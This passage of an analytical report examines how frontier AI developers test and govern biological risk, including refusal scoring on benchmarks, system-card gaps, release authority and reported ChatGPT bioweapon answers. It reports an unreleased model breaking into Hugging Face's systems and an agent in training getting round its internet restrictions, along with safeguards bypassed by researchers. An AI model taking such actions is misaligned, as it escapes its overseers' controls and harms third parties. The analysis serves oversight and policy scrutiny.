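*An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs*, which the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published in July 2026, reports that researchers got past the biological safeguards of many leading models. Its abstract also states that selected biological designs from the models "can be physically realized under controlled experimental settings". But its introduction describes a laboratory case study and then states that physical synthesis "is not executed due to biosafety compliance".

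As they stand, these statements conflict, so the laboratory claim should carry little weight. Even in the more ambitious version, the researchers physically checked only whether a host organism had produced the intended protein, which is not the same as a working virus. The paper's suggestion that some designs might be more infectious came from computer predictions. The paper gives much better evidence that safeguards can fail than that the models' designs would work as weapons.

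### Why nobody can test the whole path

A direct test of the danger would require people to make and release a dangerous pathogen. That would be a crime and, if it succeeded, could cause the catastrophe the test was meant to prevent. Researchers instead use harmless organisms, separate the work into stages and leave out the last ones. Someone then has to judge how the stages would fit together.

Small uncertainties about each stage become large ones over several stages. Suppose an attacker must succeed at three tasks in a row, and a model changes the chance of success at each by the same factor. If that factor is 1.4, Hong and colleagues' central estimate, overall success becomes about 2.7 times as likely. Across their range, the effect runs from cutting the chance to about 0.4 times what it was to multiplying a small chance by 18. Real tasks would not all be affected equally, but the calculation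 shows why even a careful trial of individual tasks is weak evidence about the whole attempt.

Sceptics stress two obstacles that exams barely cover. One is physical skill that people learn only by doing. The other is access to well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg take both seriously but think sceptics may exaggerate them. Expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above other obstacles, some tacit knowledge isn't physical, and many people already have access to a laboratory.

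Even a laboratory trial can overstate or understate the danger. It will overstate the danger if the stand-in task is too easy or if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get. It could understate the danger because volunteers have only eight weeks and can quit if they get frustrated, whereas a determined attacker might persist for much longer.

Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. Active Site's experiment ran in 2025 and its results came out in February 2026. By then, the models it had tested were no longer the latest. An eight-week trial that started when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 would barely have finished before Fable 5.2 arrived. Ho and Berg suggest running such studies regularly, perhaps every six months, since testing every release would be expensive. Between studies, a safety team would still have to estimate how much a new model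 had changed the result.

Experience can't settle the matter either. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that no AI-enabled biological attack of the kind people fear has happened. This is only slightly reassuring, because such attacks would be rare whether or not models made them easier. David Manheim, a researcher quoted in the article, points out that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and those who do rarely have the expertise or resources for a biological weapon.

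### One model on both sides of a threshold

A safety team must also decide how to mark a test, and that decision can determine whether a model passes a threshold. A recent example is GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development that OpenAI released on 30 October 2026, but only to organisations it approves. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) gives the main results from OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

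GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model at the time, which makes an unusually clean comparison possible. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the previous version as GPT-5.5 with additional training, but the company gave version 6 no additional training. It changed what the model will answer and who may use it. If GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra score differently on a test of dangerous knowledge, the reason is that one refuses more often, since both have the same knowledge.

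OpenAI developed one such test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The model attempts each question 32 times, and OpenAI scores its most frequent answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2%. If refusals score zero, GPT-Rosalind-6 gets 78.3% and GPT-6 Astra gets 63.3%. This 15-point gap comes from how often the models refuse, not from what they know, but a reader who saw only the scores might conclude that GPT-Rosalind-6 was much more dangerous.

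OpenAI's indicative threshold for High capability on this test is 80%, so GPT-Rosalind-6 would fall just short. But OpenAI also scores the same answers with every refusal counted as correct, because the model may know what it declines to reveal. That puts GPT-Rosalind-6 above the threshold, at 85.0%.

The second rule, which counts refusals as correct, surely gives the model credit for some things it doesn't know. But it adds 6.7 percentage points, and the model needs only 1.7 of them to reach the 80% line. The model would therefore belong above the line if it knew the answers to about a quarter of the questions it refused, which seems likely given that it answered most of the others correctly.

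OpenAI chose the cautious rule of counting refusals as correct answers. Under this rule, GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded the High thresholds on three of four tests, and the company kept the High rating. Without it, the model would have exceeded at most two, since the rule can only raise a score. This is some evidence that developers don't settle every doubtful point in favour of an easier release.

It isn't very strong evidence, because caution had little downside for OpenAI in this case. The company had already rated its recent leading models High, and it could hardly have given a lower rating to the same weights with fewer refusals. A score of 85% on this test also didn't risk putting the model in the Critical category. An equally cautious choice about a result that would otherwise keep a model just below Critical would reveal more about how OpenAI behaves when caution has serious consequences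 for the company.

Other testers face the same difficulty with refusals. In a report on an unreleased model, SecureBio corrected scores for refusals before comparing them, because two of the earlier models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in some test sets. At a 90% refusal rate, any corrected score depends mostly on assumptions about how the model would have done on the questions it refused.

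Less obvious details of a test can also affect its result. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected a SecureBio result in its card for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%. The original figure came from a test with web search on, while the comparison models had been tested without it. The error was small, but nobody could have detected it from the score alone.

### What system cards leave out

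Outsiders can judge choices like these only if developers disclose them, as OpenAI did with its two ways of marking refusals. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked developers' disclosures against STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks that McCaslin and others had developed in consultation with experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers, for example, how many questions a test contains, how the developer marked the answers and how well humans did.

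An assessment against STREAM's 23 criteria covered the cards for three models from spring 2025, chosen because they were among the most detailed available: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight criteria were fully met by at least one card, another eight were only partly met by any card, and the remaining seven were met by none. The reporting on each individual test met fewer criteria. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, even counting those partly met, and Google DeepMind at most five of 19. OpenAI met 11 of 20 for one test but only eight of 22 for another.

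No company gave an example question, fully described how its testers had tried to get the best performance out of the model, or specified what result would have shown its conclusion to be wrong. The last omission is the most serious for anyone worried about bias. If a team doesn't say in advance what score would be alarming, it can call almost any result acceptable without appearing to change its mind. Naming a score would oblige the team to explain itself if the model reached it.

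Developers could not have been following STREAM at the time, because it came out after these cards. Deciding whether a card met a criterion also took some judgement. Two analysts usually rated each test separately. The three authors then settled any disagreements and sent the ratings to the companies' safety teams for comment. The figures are a reasonable guide to what the cards of early 2025 lacked, but later cards may be better.

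An omission can mislead readers even when every reported number is accurate. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on VCT, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested that the newer model was no better at virology. But OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model selects a single answer. When SecureBio tested both models on the version that requires the model to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier format had hidden. OpenAI had mentioned the format, and SecureBio published its recommended method only later, so there is no sign of deception.

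In its model card, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the human score for VCT came from the harder version of that test. The card showed steady progress from one Gemini model to the next, but readers could not tell from it that the latest had caught up with experts.

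Ho and Berg questioned a risk threshold in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. In a trial of how well people could plan the acquisition of a biological weapon, participants with only the internet scored 25%, and Anthropic treated a fivefold improvement as the sign of significant additional risk. That would require a score of 125%, which is impossible if the scale stops at 100%. Anthropic did not state whether scores could go higher.

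Yet Anthropic published more than the other developers in the review. Its card covered ten biological evaluations, while OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini covered four and had a shorter biology section than some of OpenAI's earlier cards. Ho and Berg found no information about whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological danger. xAI has since published some in its *Grok 4 model card* (2025), which identifies biology as the area of highest concern and states that the model's abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines". Criticism of incomplete cards therefore falls mostly on the companies that publish them, and it would be a pity if this discouraged the others from publishing.

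Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety practices, argues that companies report high scores on tests of dangerous capabilities and then conclude that the model is safe enough, without explaining how that follows from the results. More complete tables would not answer this objection. Suppose a model beats virologists on VCT, but its developer believes that a novice still couldn't use it to make a weapon. The developer may be right, perhaps because of the physical obstacles that sceptics describe. But VCT doesn't test whether those obstacles would stop a novice, so the developer should give its evidence that they would.

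### Secrecy and caution

Developers have good reason to withhold some details of these tests. A detailed account of which dangerous tasks a model performs well would help an attacker, and the questions themselves might too. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well because they had memorized the answers. Ho and Berg accept that the trade-offs are difficult.

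Reed and colleagues don't think secrecy explains everything developers leave out. Disclosing whether a scale stops at 100%, who attacked the safeguards, or whether the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities would not help anyone make a weapon. They suggest publishing one example question with the sensitive parts removed. They also gave developers credit for details withheld for security reasons if a third party had confirmed them. Biosecurity is therefore a reason to restrict who sees the evidence, but not to stop everyone outside the company from checking it.

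A second reply is that a developer can prepare for danger without first proving it exists. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Ho and Berg consider this largely justified, even though they found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. OpenAI has reasoned the same way about its High threshold. If an unclear result leads to stronger safeguards, the company's interest in a reassuring result does much less harm.

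This works well as long as the developer follows the same rule at every threshold, which Anthropic did not do at CB-2. In 2025, the company applied the stricter standard because it could not rule out the danger, but in 2026 it accepted some doubt about Mythos 5.1 and kept the lower rating.

Anthropic could fairly reply that doubt comes in degrees, and that a company which always assumed the worst would withhold useful models from scientists for no benefit. Someone then has to judge how much doubt is too much, because the test results do not determine it.

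## Who can stop a release under the companies' own rules

Under their companies' safety frameworks, senior executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decide how much doubt about a model is acceptable. Safety staff prepare the evidence and make recommendations, and directors can intervene, but a safety team that wants to stop a release usually has to persuade someone above it.

### OpenAI's advisory group

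OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties in California and the European Union, but it wrote that the older document "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

Before a release, OpenAI employees run automated tests for dangerous abilities and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from several parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has reached a threshold and can ask for deeper study. If the model has reached the High threshold for biology, the group also reviews a report on the safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence or recommend stronger protections. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or badly injured,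 or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision. That person can reject the group's advice, accept the remaining risk, or decide without the group's participation. The framework explicitly says the group cannot "filibuster".

The group also depends on the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, decides whether to renew them, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. The framework has no rule about members' pay, so it doesn't prevent their bonuses or shares from rewarding a launch. Under the framework, their recommendations should also be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk of severe harm. The group does have some power of its own. It approves the descriptions of how an attacker might cause harm, which the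 tests depend on, and decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear.

The strongest check at OpenAI is the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can demand reports and review decisions. The board can reverse a decision or order a different course. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. But the framework doesn't require the committee to approve a release beforehand, or the chief executive to tell the committee whenever he rejects the advisory group's advice. Directors can therefore stop a dangerous release only if they learn of the disagreement in time.

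Any OpenAI employee can request a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, apart from highly sensitive details, and can report a suspected breach of the framework. OpenAI has committed to publishing its test results and its reasons for releasing a major model, with redactions where necessary, but not the group's recommendation, so someone reading a system card might not learn that the group had objected.

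OpenAI has since added checks at earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company's judgements at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every release that the framework covers. The looser wording may simply reflect the larger number of decisions. The group also now settles disagreements over whether to make a safety incident public, which any employee can propose, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November document.

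### Does the framework guarantee anything?

Some researchers think these rules have very little force. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, classified the framework's provisions by whether each one allows, encourages, requests or demands an action. They reserved "demand" for requirements that nobody can work around, and found none in the framework.

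Under OpenAI's framework, every covered model "undergoes" the automated tests before release, and the covered models include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release to the public. Biology is one of the three areas the tests must address. This is firmer than Coggins and colleagues suggest in their first conclusion, that the framework does not demand evaluation of any risk. They infer that the chief executive can skip the tests from the provision that lets him decide without the advisory group, but deciding without the group is different from skipping the tests.

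They are right that nothing in the document would physically or legally prevent him from doing so, but by that standard almost no company policy demands anything. A more specific weakness is that only the automated tests are compulsory. Laboratory studies, questioning by experts and tests by outsiders are optional, and the advisory group may stop after the automated tests if the scores fall below the levels OpenAI has set. The required tests are therefore similar to the exams whose results are hardest to relate to real danger.

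The second conclusion, that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" ability to cause severe harm, seems overstated. An earlier version of the framework had low and medium ratings, but OpenAI dropped them because they had played no practical part in its decisions. It now requires special safeguards only for models rated High or above. The framework therefore allows the release of a model just below High, but does not seem to encourage it.

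The text better supports the third conclusion, that the chief executive can approve a release against the safety group's advice, because he makes the final decision and can accept remaining risks. But the framework also requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before a High model is released, so in practice he would have to claim that the safeguards were good enough. This would rarely be difficult, because the evidence leaves so much to judgement.

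Coggins and colleagues doubt that the board would restrain Sam Altman, the chief executive, partly because they believed he helped lead the board's safety committee. They relied on an announcement from May 2024, but Altman left the committee that September, so this objection was out of date when they published it. They also point to November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. That dispute showed that directors could have a clear legal power and still be unable to use it against a popular chief executive, though it was not over a biological rating.

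### Anthropic's officer and trust

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive shared the final decision on a model's rating and release with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company applies its rules. The two had to inform the board before going ahead. Because the chief executive needed the officer's agreement, the officer had more power than an adviser would. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, who understands the science but, as a founder with a large stake in the company's success, is not insulated from the pressure to release.

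Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can appoint directors. Since version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026, Anthropic has published Risk Reports that estimate the combined danger from all its released models. Version 3.2, which followed in April, gave the trust the right to request an outside review of these reports, approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses, and receive regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026, log of changes).

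The trust's power to approve the reviewers is important because a company that picks its own reviewers can pick lenient ones. But the reviewers only assess a report and cannot block a release, and the trust has to request the review. If Anthropic released a model during the review, the findings might come too late to prevent harm. The trust's power to appoint directors gives it more influence over the company in the long run than over any particular launch.

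Anthropic employees who think the company has broken its policy can report it, and the company prohibits retaliation. In February it added more ways to report concerns and allowed staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Reporting would help most if executives had clearly ignored a requirement, and less if they had followed the procedure but reached an optimistic conclusion, because the policy lets them make that judgement.

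### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case, a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable, once a model reaches one of the framework's danger levels. General release can go ahead only after a corporate governance body finds the argument adequate. As written, this is a stronger barrier than OpenAI's advisory group, because the body must approve the case rather than just comment on it. The body is part of Google, however, and the framework gives no outsider the power to block a release. Google also aims to inform governments if a model that reaches a danger level poses a serious risk to public safety that the company hasn't managed to reduce.

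In its February 2025 framework, Meta undertakes not to release a model at its high-risk level until it has reduced the risk, and to stop developing a model at its critical level. In August 2025, xAI set a numerical target for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests. A numerical target leaves executives less room to argue about the result. But both companies judge their own models, and xAI's figure depends on which requests it includes and how hard its testers try to get round the refusals.

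### What a rival's release permits

OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its own requirements in an area where a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

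OpenAI reasons that its safeguards achieve less once an attacker can use an unprotected model instead. This makes sense, but the conditions can be easy to meet when a rival is careless. Suppose a rival's model answers half of the dangerous requests in a test and OpenAI's answers 2%. OpenAI could weaken its filters until its model answered 20% and still be far more protective than the rival.

Whether that would increase the overall risk depends on how much the two models' refusals overlap. If OpenAI's model answered only requests that the rival's also answered, an attacker would gain nothing. If the refusals were independent, the share of requests answered by at least one model would rise from 51% to 60%. OpenAI might consider this increase small and others might not, but the framework lets OpenAI decide.

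The public announcement is the best protection against abuse of this clause, since outsiders could dispute OpenAI's reasoning. But the advisory group also considers the existing risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient in ordinary cases. The framework doesn't specify whether the conditions on announcing and justifying a change apply to these decisions. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence a decision without anyone formally lowering a requirement.

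The definition of High is better protected from competition because OpenAI measures a model's help to a novice against that of tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If it compared each model with what rivals offered at the time, every new release could look harmless because earlier releases had already made the same information available.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, released in February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The earlier policies containing that pledge had allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a less careful company passed a threshold first. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

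Anthropic argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose customers, influence and the ability to study the most advanced models. Five weeks later, after readers had asked about the wording, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. It had always had that freedom, but the pledge mattered because it would have required Anthropic to pause even when its executives preferred not to.

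Critics can reply that every company can make the same argument at once. If each will pause only when it has a comfortable lead, none will pause while several are close together, which is also when competition puts the most pressure on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are that close now. The race model described above leads to a similar conclusion. Coggins and colleagues also cite OpenAI's rival clause as support for the view that companies will race to the bottom without outside regulation.

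A company worried about pausing alone could keep a conditional pledge, promising to pause if its main rivals did the same and they all let each other check. This would put the company at little disadvantage if the others refused, and would make agreement easier if they were willing. Anthropic's new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry, but these don't commit any company to follow them.

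The argument against pausing alone is also weaker for biological safeguards than for halting development. Amodei estimates that bioweapon classifiers are only a small part of running costs, so a company can keep paying for them without falling behind, while a long pause in training might let competitors overtake it. The danger of falling behind is therefore a poor reason to weaken filters that already work, but a better reason not to promise an indefinite halt when nobody knows how to make a model safe enough. A company might face that situation at CB-2 or Critical.

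### Who can change the rules

Executives can avoid overriding a threshold by changing it. At OpenAI, the advisory group comments on proposed changes to the framework, but the leadership decides, as it does with releases. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit its criteria for severe harm and that it would handle the problem through other policies.

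Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy since September 2023, four of them between February and May 2026. The latest, which took effect on 26 May 2026, raised the CB-2 threshold for novel weapons, or clarified it, according to Anthropic. In June the company judged that Mythos 5 fell below CB-2. Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the danger it is concerned about, which may well be true. But a company that changes a threshold shortly before a close decision can't expect outsiders to treat the result as if it had fixed the threshold in advance. To its credit, Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its policy, so critics can at least see when it makes such changes.

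OpenAI is overdue for a change that should make its rules stricter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had decided to replace much of the Preparedness Framework. During a test in July, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had underestimated the model's abilities and so had not been monitoring it. The company also thought its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

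In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, the company rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the old text. That text requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it decides when the halt can end.

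The rewrite had apparently still not appeared by late November. On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safer training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as still "working on a framework to codify these practices". The November document describes current practice, including new safety reviews and safety cases, but does not announce a replacement for the framework. This matters because the Critical threshold for biology has the same rule about halting development, and OpenAI is already preparing to cross that threshold.

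The company has nonetheless stopped work without a new rulebook. In August it held back training runs that did not meet its new monitoring requirements, although the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed. Amelia Glaese, a vice president responsible for research and safety, told the press that staff would have to wait until the requirements were met, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra too. These decisions show that its executives will sometimes accept an expensive delay, but they followed an embarrassing break-in at another company, and there may be no such warning before a biological danger.

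### Time to test

A safety team needs enough time to test a model as well as the authority to stop its release. If executives set a launch date before testing begins, the team may have time to finish only some of its tests, and an unfinished test seldom produces a finding that could justify a delay. The release can then go ahead without anyone overruling the team.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. One person who had tested GPT-4, which came out in 2023, said they got six months. For o3, some testers had less than a week. People who had worked on the tests told the newspaper that competition had led OpenAI to shorten the testing and that it had become less thorough. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its methods.

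Both accounts could be true. A computer can mark thousands of exam answers overnight, so a shorter schedule need not mean fewer questions. But automation doesn't speed up a cell culture or give an expert time to discover an unexpected way of using the model, so a shorter schedule would mainly curtail the longer and more realistic tests. OpenAI updated its framework within days of the report and cited more frequent releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with "periodic deeper dives" to check them. The framework sets no minimum time for the automated tests or the deeper dives.

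Anthropic has also found that a deadline can make a test worse. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after the three-month limit in its own policy, because the team had used the extra time to get better performance out of the model. Some of its tests had also left out basic techniques for doing this, an omission that can make a model look less capable than it is. Anthropic then extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation". This gave the testers more time, but it also meant a model could improve for longer without anyone checking. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and outsiders know about them only because it chose to report them.

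No comparable figures for biological testing have come out since the Financial Times report. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new requirements were slowing the pace of releases, which suggests that testers now have more time, but it did not say how many days. It did give dates for a recent halt. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after an agent in training got round its internet restrictions, 日本時事新聞 reports.

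Staffing also limits what a team can do in the time it has. In December 2025, OpenAI was looking for a new head of preparedness to lead the technical work under its framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). It had already been treating its leading models as High in biology for months. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits in its framework to spending a set share of its budget on biological testing, or to delaying a launch if the team is short-staffed.

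## Reported cases of pressure on biological safeguards

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic can accept a risk that worries their safety staff, but that doesn't show they have weakened biological safeguards this way. The evidence that commercial pressure has changed such decisions comes mostly from journalists, and its quality varies. Documents and named witnesses are stronger evidence than unnamed sources, whose position and motives readers can't check. Even a well-documented decision may reflect an honest disagreement about the danger, so blaming pressure requires some sign that the company would have decided differently without a launch date to meet or customers to please.

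### ChatGPT's answers about weapons and poisons

The most serious allegations about biology concern GPT-5. On 26 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons, and that some had received usable answers. According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, OpenAI employees thought that even high-school biology students could follow some of the instructions. Employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, yet OpenAI reportedly lowered the model's risk rating in autumn 2025. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would block health researchers.

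*Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) states that the Journal drew on current and former employees of the major AI companies, including OpenAI, and on policy advisers and bioweapons researchers. Employees could have witnessed the discussions about refusals and ratings, but readers can't tell which source supplied which claim. The claim that users made these requests is more certain than the others, because OpenAI itself told the newspaper that most of the requests concerned poisons.

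According to Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster that retold the Journal's report at length, some users also asked ChatGPT how to spread pathogens through the air, and one asked how to make a virus resist its vaccine. ChatGPT reportedly gave instructions in these cases too. Specialists in biology and terrorism later reviewed the conversations and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate".

An accurate answer doesn't necessarily provide uplift, since a textbook may contain the same information. Pearl thinks that reliable books are probably still more dangerous than AI models. But a book can't adapt an explanation to a beginner or answer follow-up questions, and the Journal described ChatGPT as answering "patiently". The reviewers' verdict shows that some answers were correct, but not how much closer they brought anyone to a weapon.

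It is also unclear how often the safeguards failed. ChatGPT handles about 2.5 billion requests a day, so a few hundred people are a tiny share of its users. The proportion of dangerous requests that got a dangerous answer would be more useful. If 500 people asked, the safeguards worked fairly well if ten of them received real help, but barely worked if 300 did. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* reports that OpenAI's systems blocked most of the dangerous requests, but the other accounts don't include this detail.

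OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse requests for harmful instructions, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain dangerous biological information. It suspended the users' accounts, so its monitoring did catch them, but in some cases only after they had received answers. OpenAI had planned for this possibility, writing in the GPT-5 card that if a dangerous answer got past its filters, it would detect the misuse and respond before it led to severe harm.

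Antena 3, citing people familiar with the case, reports that an OpenAI user asked how to make a highly toxic poison, received detailed instructions and then said they intended to kill their parents. OpenAI reportedly suspended the account without alerting anyone. Federal law did not require it to tell the police, but the decision is important because a suspended user still has the instructions and can open another company's chatbot.

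OpenAI says that it notifies the authorities when a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to other people. It may have decided that this user was joking or testing the chatbot, but its general statement doesn't explain why a named target and a set of instructions fell short of that standard. Release pressure is also a weak explanation, because calling the police would not have delayed a launch, although a company may worry that customers will leave if they think it reports their conversations. The case suggests a poor decision or a very high threshold for reporting more than a rush to release.

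### What happened when

Some accounts of the Journal's report are unclear about the order of events, which affects how bad OpenAI's decisions look. The earliest event was in 2024, when Ryan Beiermeister, then at OpenAI, reportedly pushed for systems to detect dangerous users. She can't have been reacting to GPT-5's answers, because GPT-5 did not yet exist.

In June 2025, Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said he expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the High level (Fortune, 2025). The company gave ChatGPT agent that rating in July, according to Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025). OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and published its High rating the same day, so its concern was public at launch, although The Decoder describes the company as having flagged the model "internally" that summer.

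By then OpenAI had built something like what Beiermeister reportedly wanted. Its GPT-5 system card describes such monitoring and measures to stop banned users from returning under new accounts. Her efforts may have helped bring this about, or colleagues may have resisted them for a year. Either way, her efforts are weak evidence that OpenAI ignored a warning about biology, because it adopted such a system before releasing GPT-5.

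The timing of the users' requests is less certain. Pearl places them in summer 2025, while The Decoder says they have arrived since then. OpenAI would need a good explanation for lowering the rating that autumn if it already knew about the dangerous answers, but the decision looks more innocent if most of them came later.

### What OpenAI downgraded

The reported downgrade conflicts with OpenAI's public documents. OpenAI still gives the reasoning model a biological rating of High in its GPT-5 card. It left that rating unchanged when it added a section on other tests to the card in April 2026, months after the supposed downgrade. It also rated GPT-5.6 High in July 2026, the month the Journal's report appeared.

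The two may both be true if OpenAI lowered a different rating. The High rating describes what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards. Staff might separately estimate the danger that remains after safeguards are added, and they could lower that estimate as the filters improve without changing the High rating.

The name GPT-5 also covers several models. OpenAI gave the High rating to the reasoning version, and the product sends easier questions to a faster one. A newspaper might have reported a change to one model's rating as a change to "GPT-5". OpenAI may also have stopped treating the reasoning model as High for a time and never corrected the card. That would be the worst explanation, because OpenAI's framework ties its special biological safeguards to the rating, and outsiders would have kept believing that those safeguards were compulsory.

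No public information shows which of these explanations is right. The first seems the most likely because it doesn't require the card to be false or anyone to have misread which model was involved, but it is still a guess. OpenAI could settle the question by saying which rating it changed and what the levels were before and after.

Even if OpenAI did lower the rating, it could have done so honestly. When it rated GPT-5 High, it wrote that the model was "on the cusp" of the threshold and that the main purpose was to prepare the organisation for more capable updates. A company that raises a rating as a precaution should be free to lower it when better evidence arrives, or it will hesitate to raise it next time. But if employees had already found accurate answers about weapons, those answers were evidence against a downgrade.

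### Refusing fewer questions

The instruction that models should not refuse too often is the closest thing to direct evidence of pressure in the GPT-5 case. It has an obvious commercial motive, because a chatbot that refuses harmless questions is annoying to use. It also has a legitimate scientific motive, as OpenAI's own test results illustrate.

On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the company's main biology classifier caught 84% of the answers it should have blocked, but 35% of the answers it flagged should not have been flagged. Errors would probably be rarer on ordinary questions, but no setting would eliminate both missed answers and false alarms.

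In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had chosen to catch as many dangerous conversations as possible, even if that meant blocking safe ones. It thought it was more likely to refuse too much than too little. The executives' reported instruction favored blocking fewer conversations. The accounts don't establish when they gave it or whether anyone changed a filter as a result, so it could have been anything from a general reminder to a decision that let dangerous answers through.

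The needs of health researchers also support a trusted-access scheme better than they support a more permissive public chatbot. OpenAI was already building such a scheme for life scientists, so if researchers were the main concern, it could have enrolled them and kept the public filters strict. But many people with good reasons to ask about disease, such as students, nurses and worried patients, would never qualify. Someone who cared only about public health might therefore have told staff the same thing.

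Anthropic announced the change when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology filters, so outsiders could at least test the result. Both companies want their models to refuse less, and that is a failure only if it lets dangerous answers through.

There is some evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. It built biological safety filters for ChatGPT agent, which a company that cared only about sales probably wouldn't have done. NTI, a non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear and biological threats, called the biosecurity work on ChatGPT agent "an industry-leading example for responsible development". OpenAI used the same filters for GPT-5, although it did not test them again for the new model. NTI's praise in July was for the design, however, and doesn't show how well the filters worked for millions of users in the autumn.

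### An expert who thought the fix was inadequate

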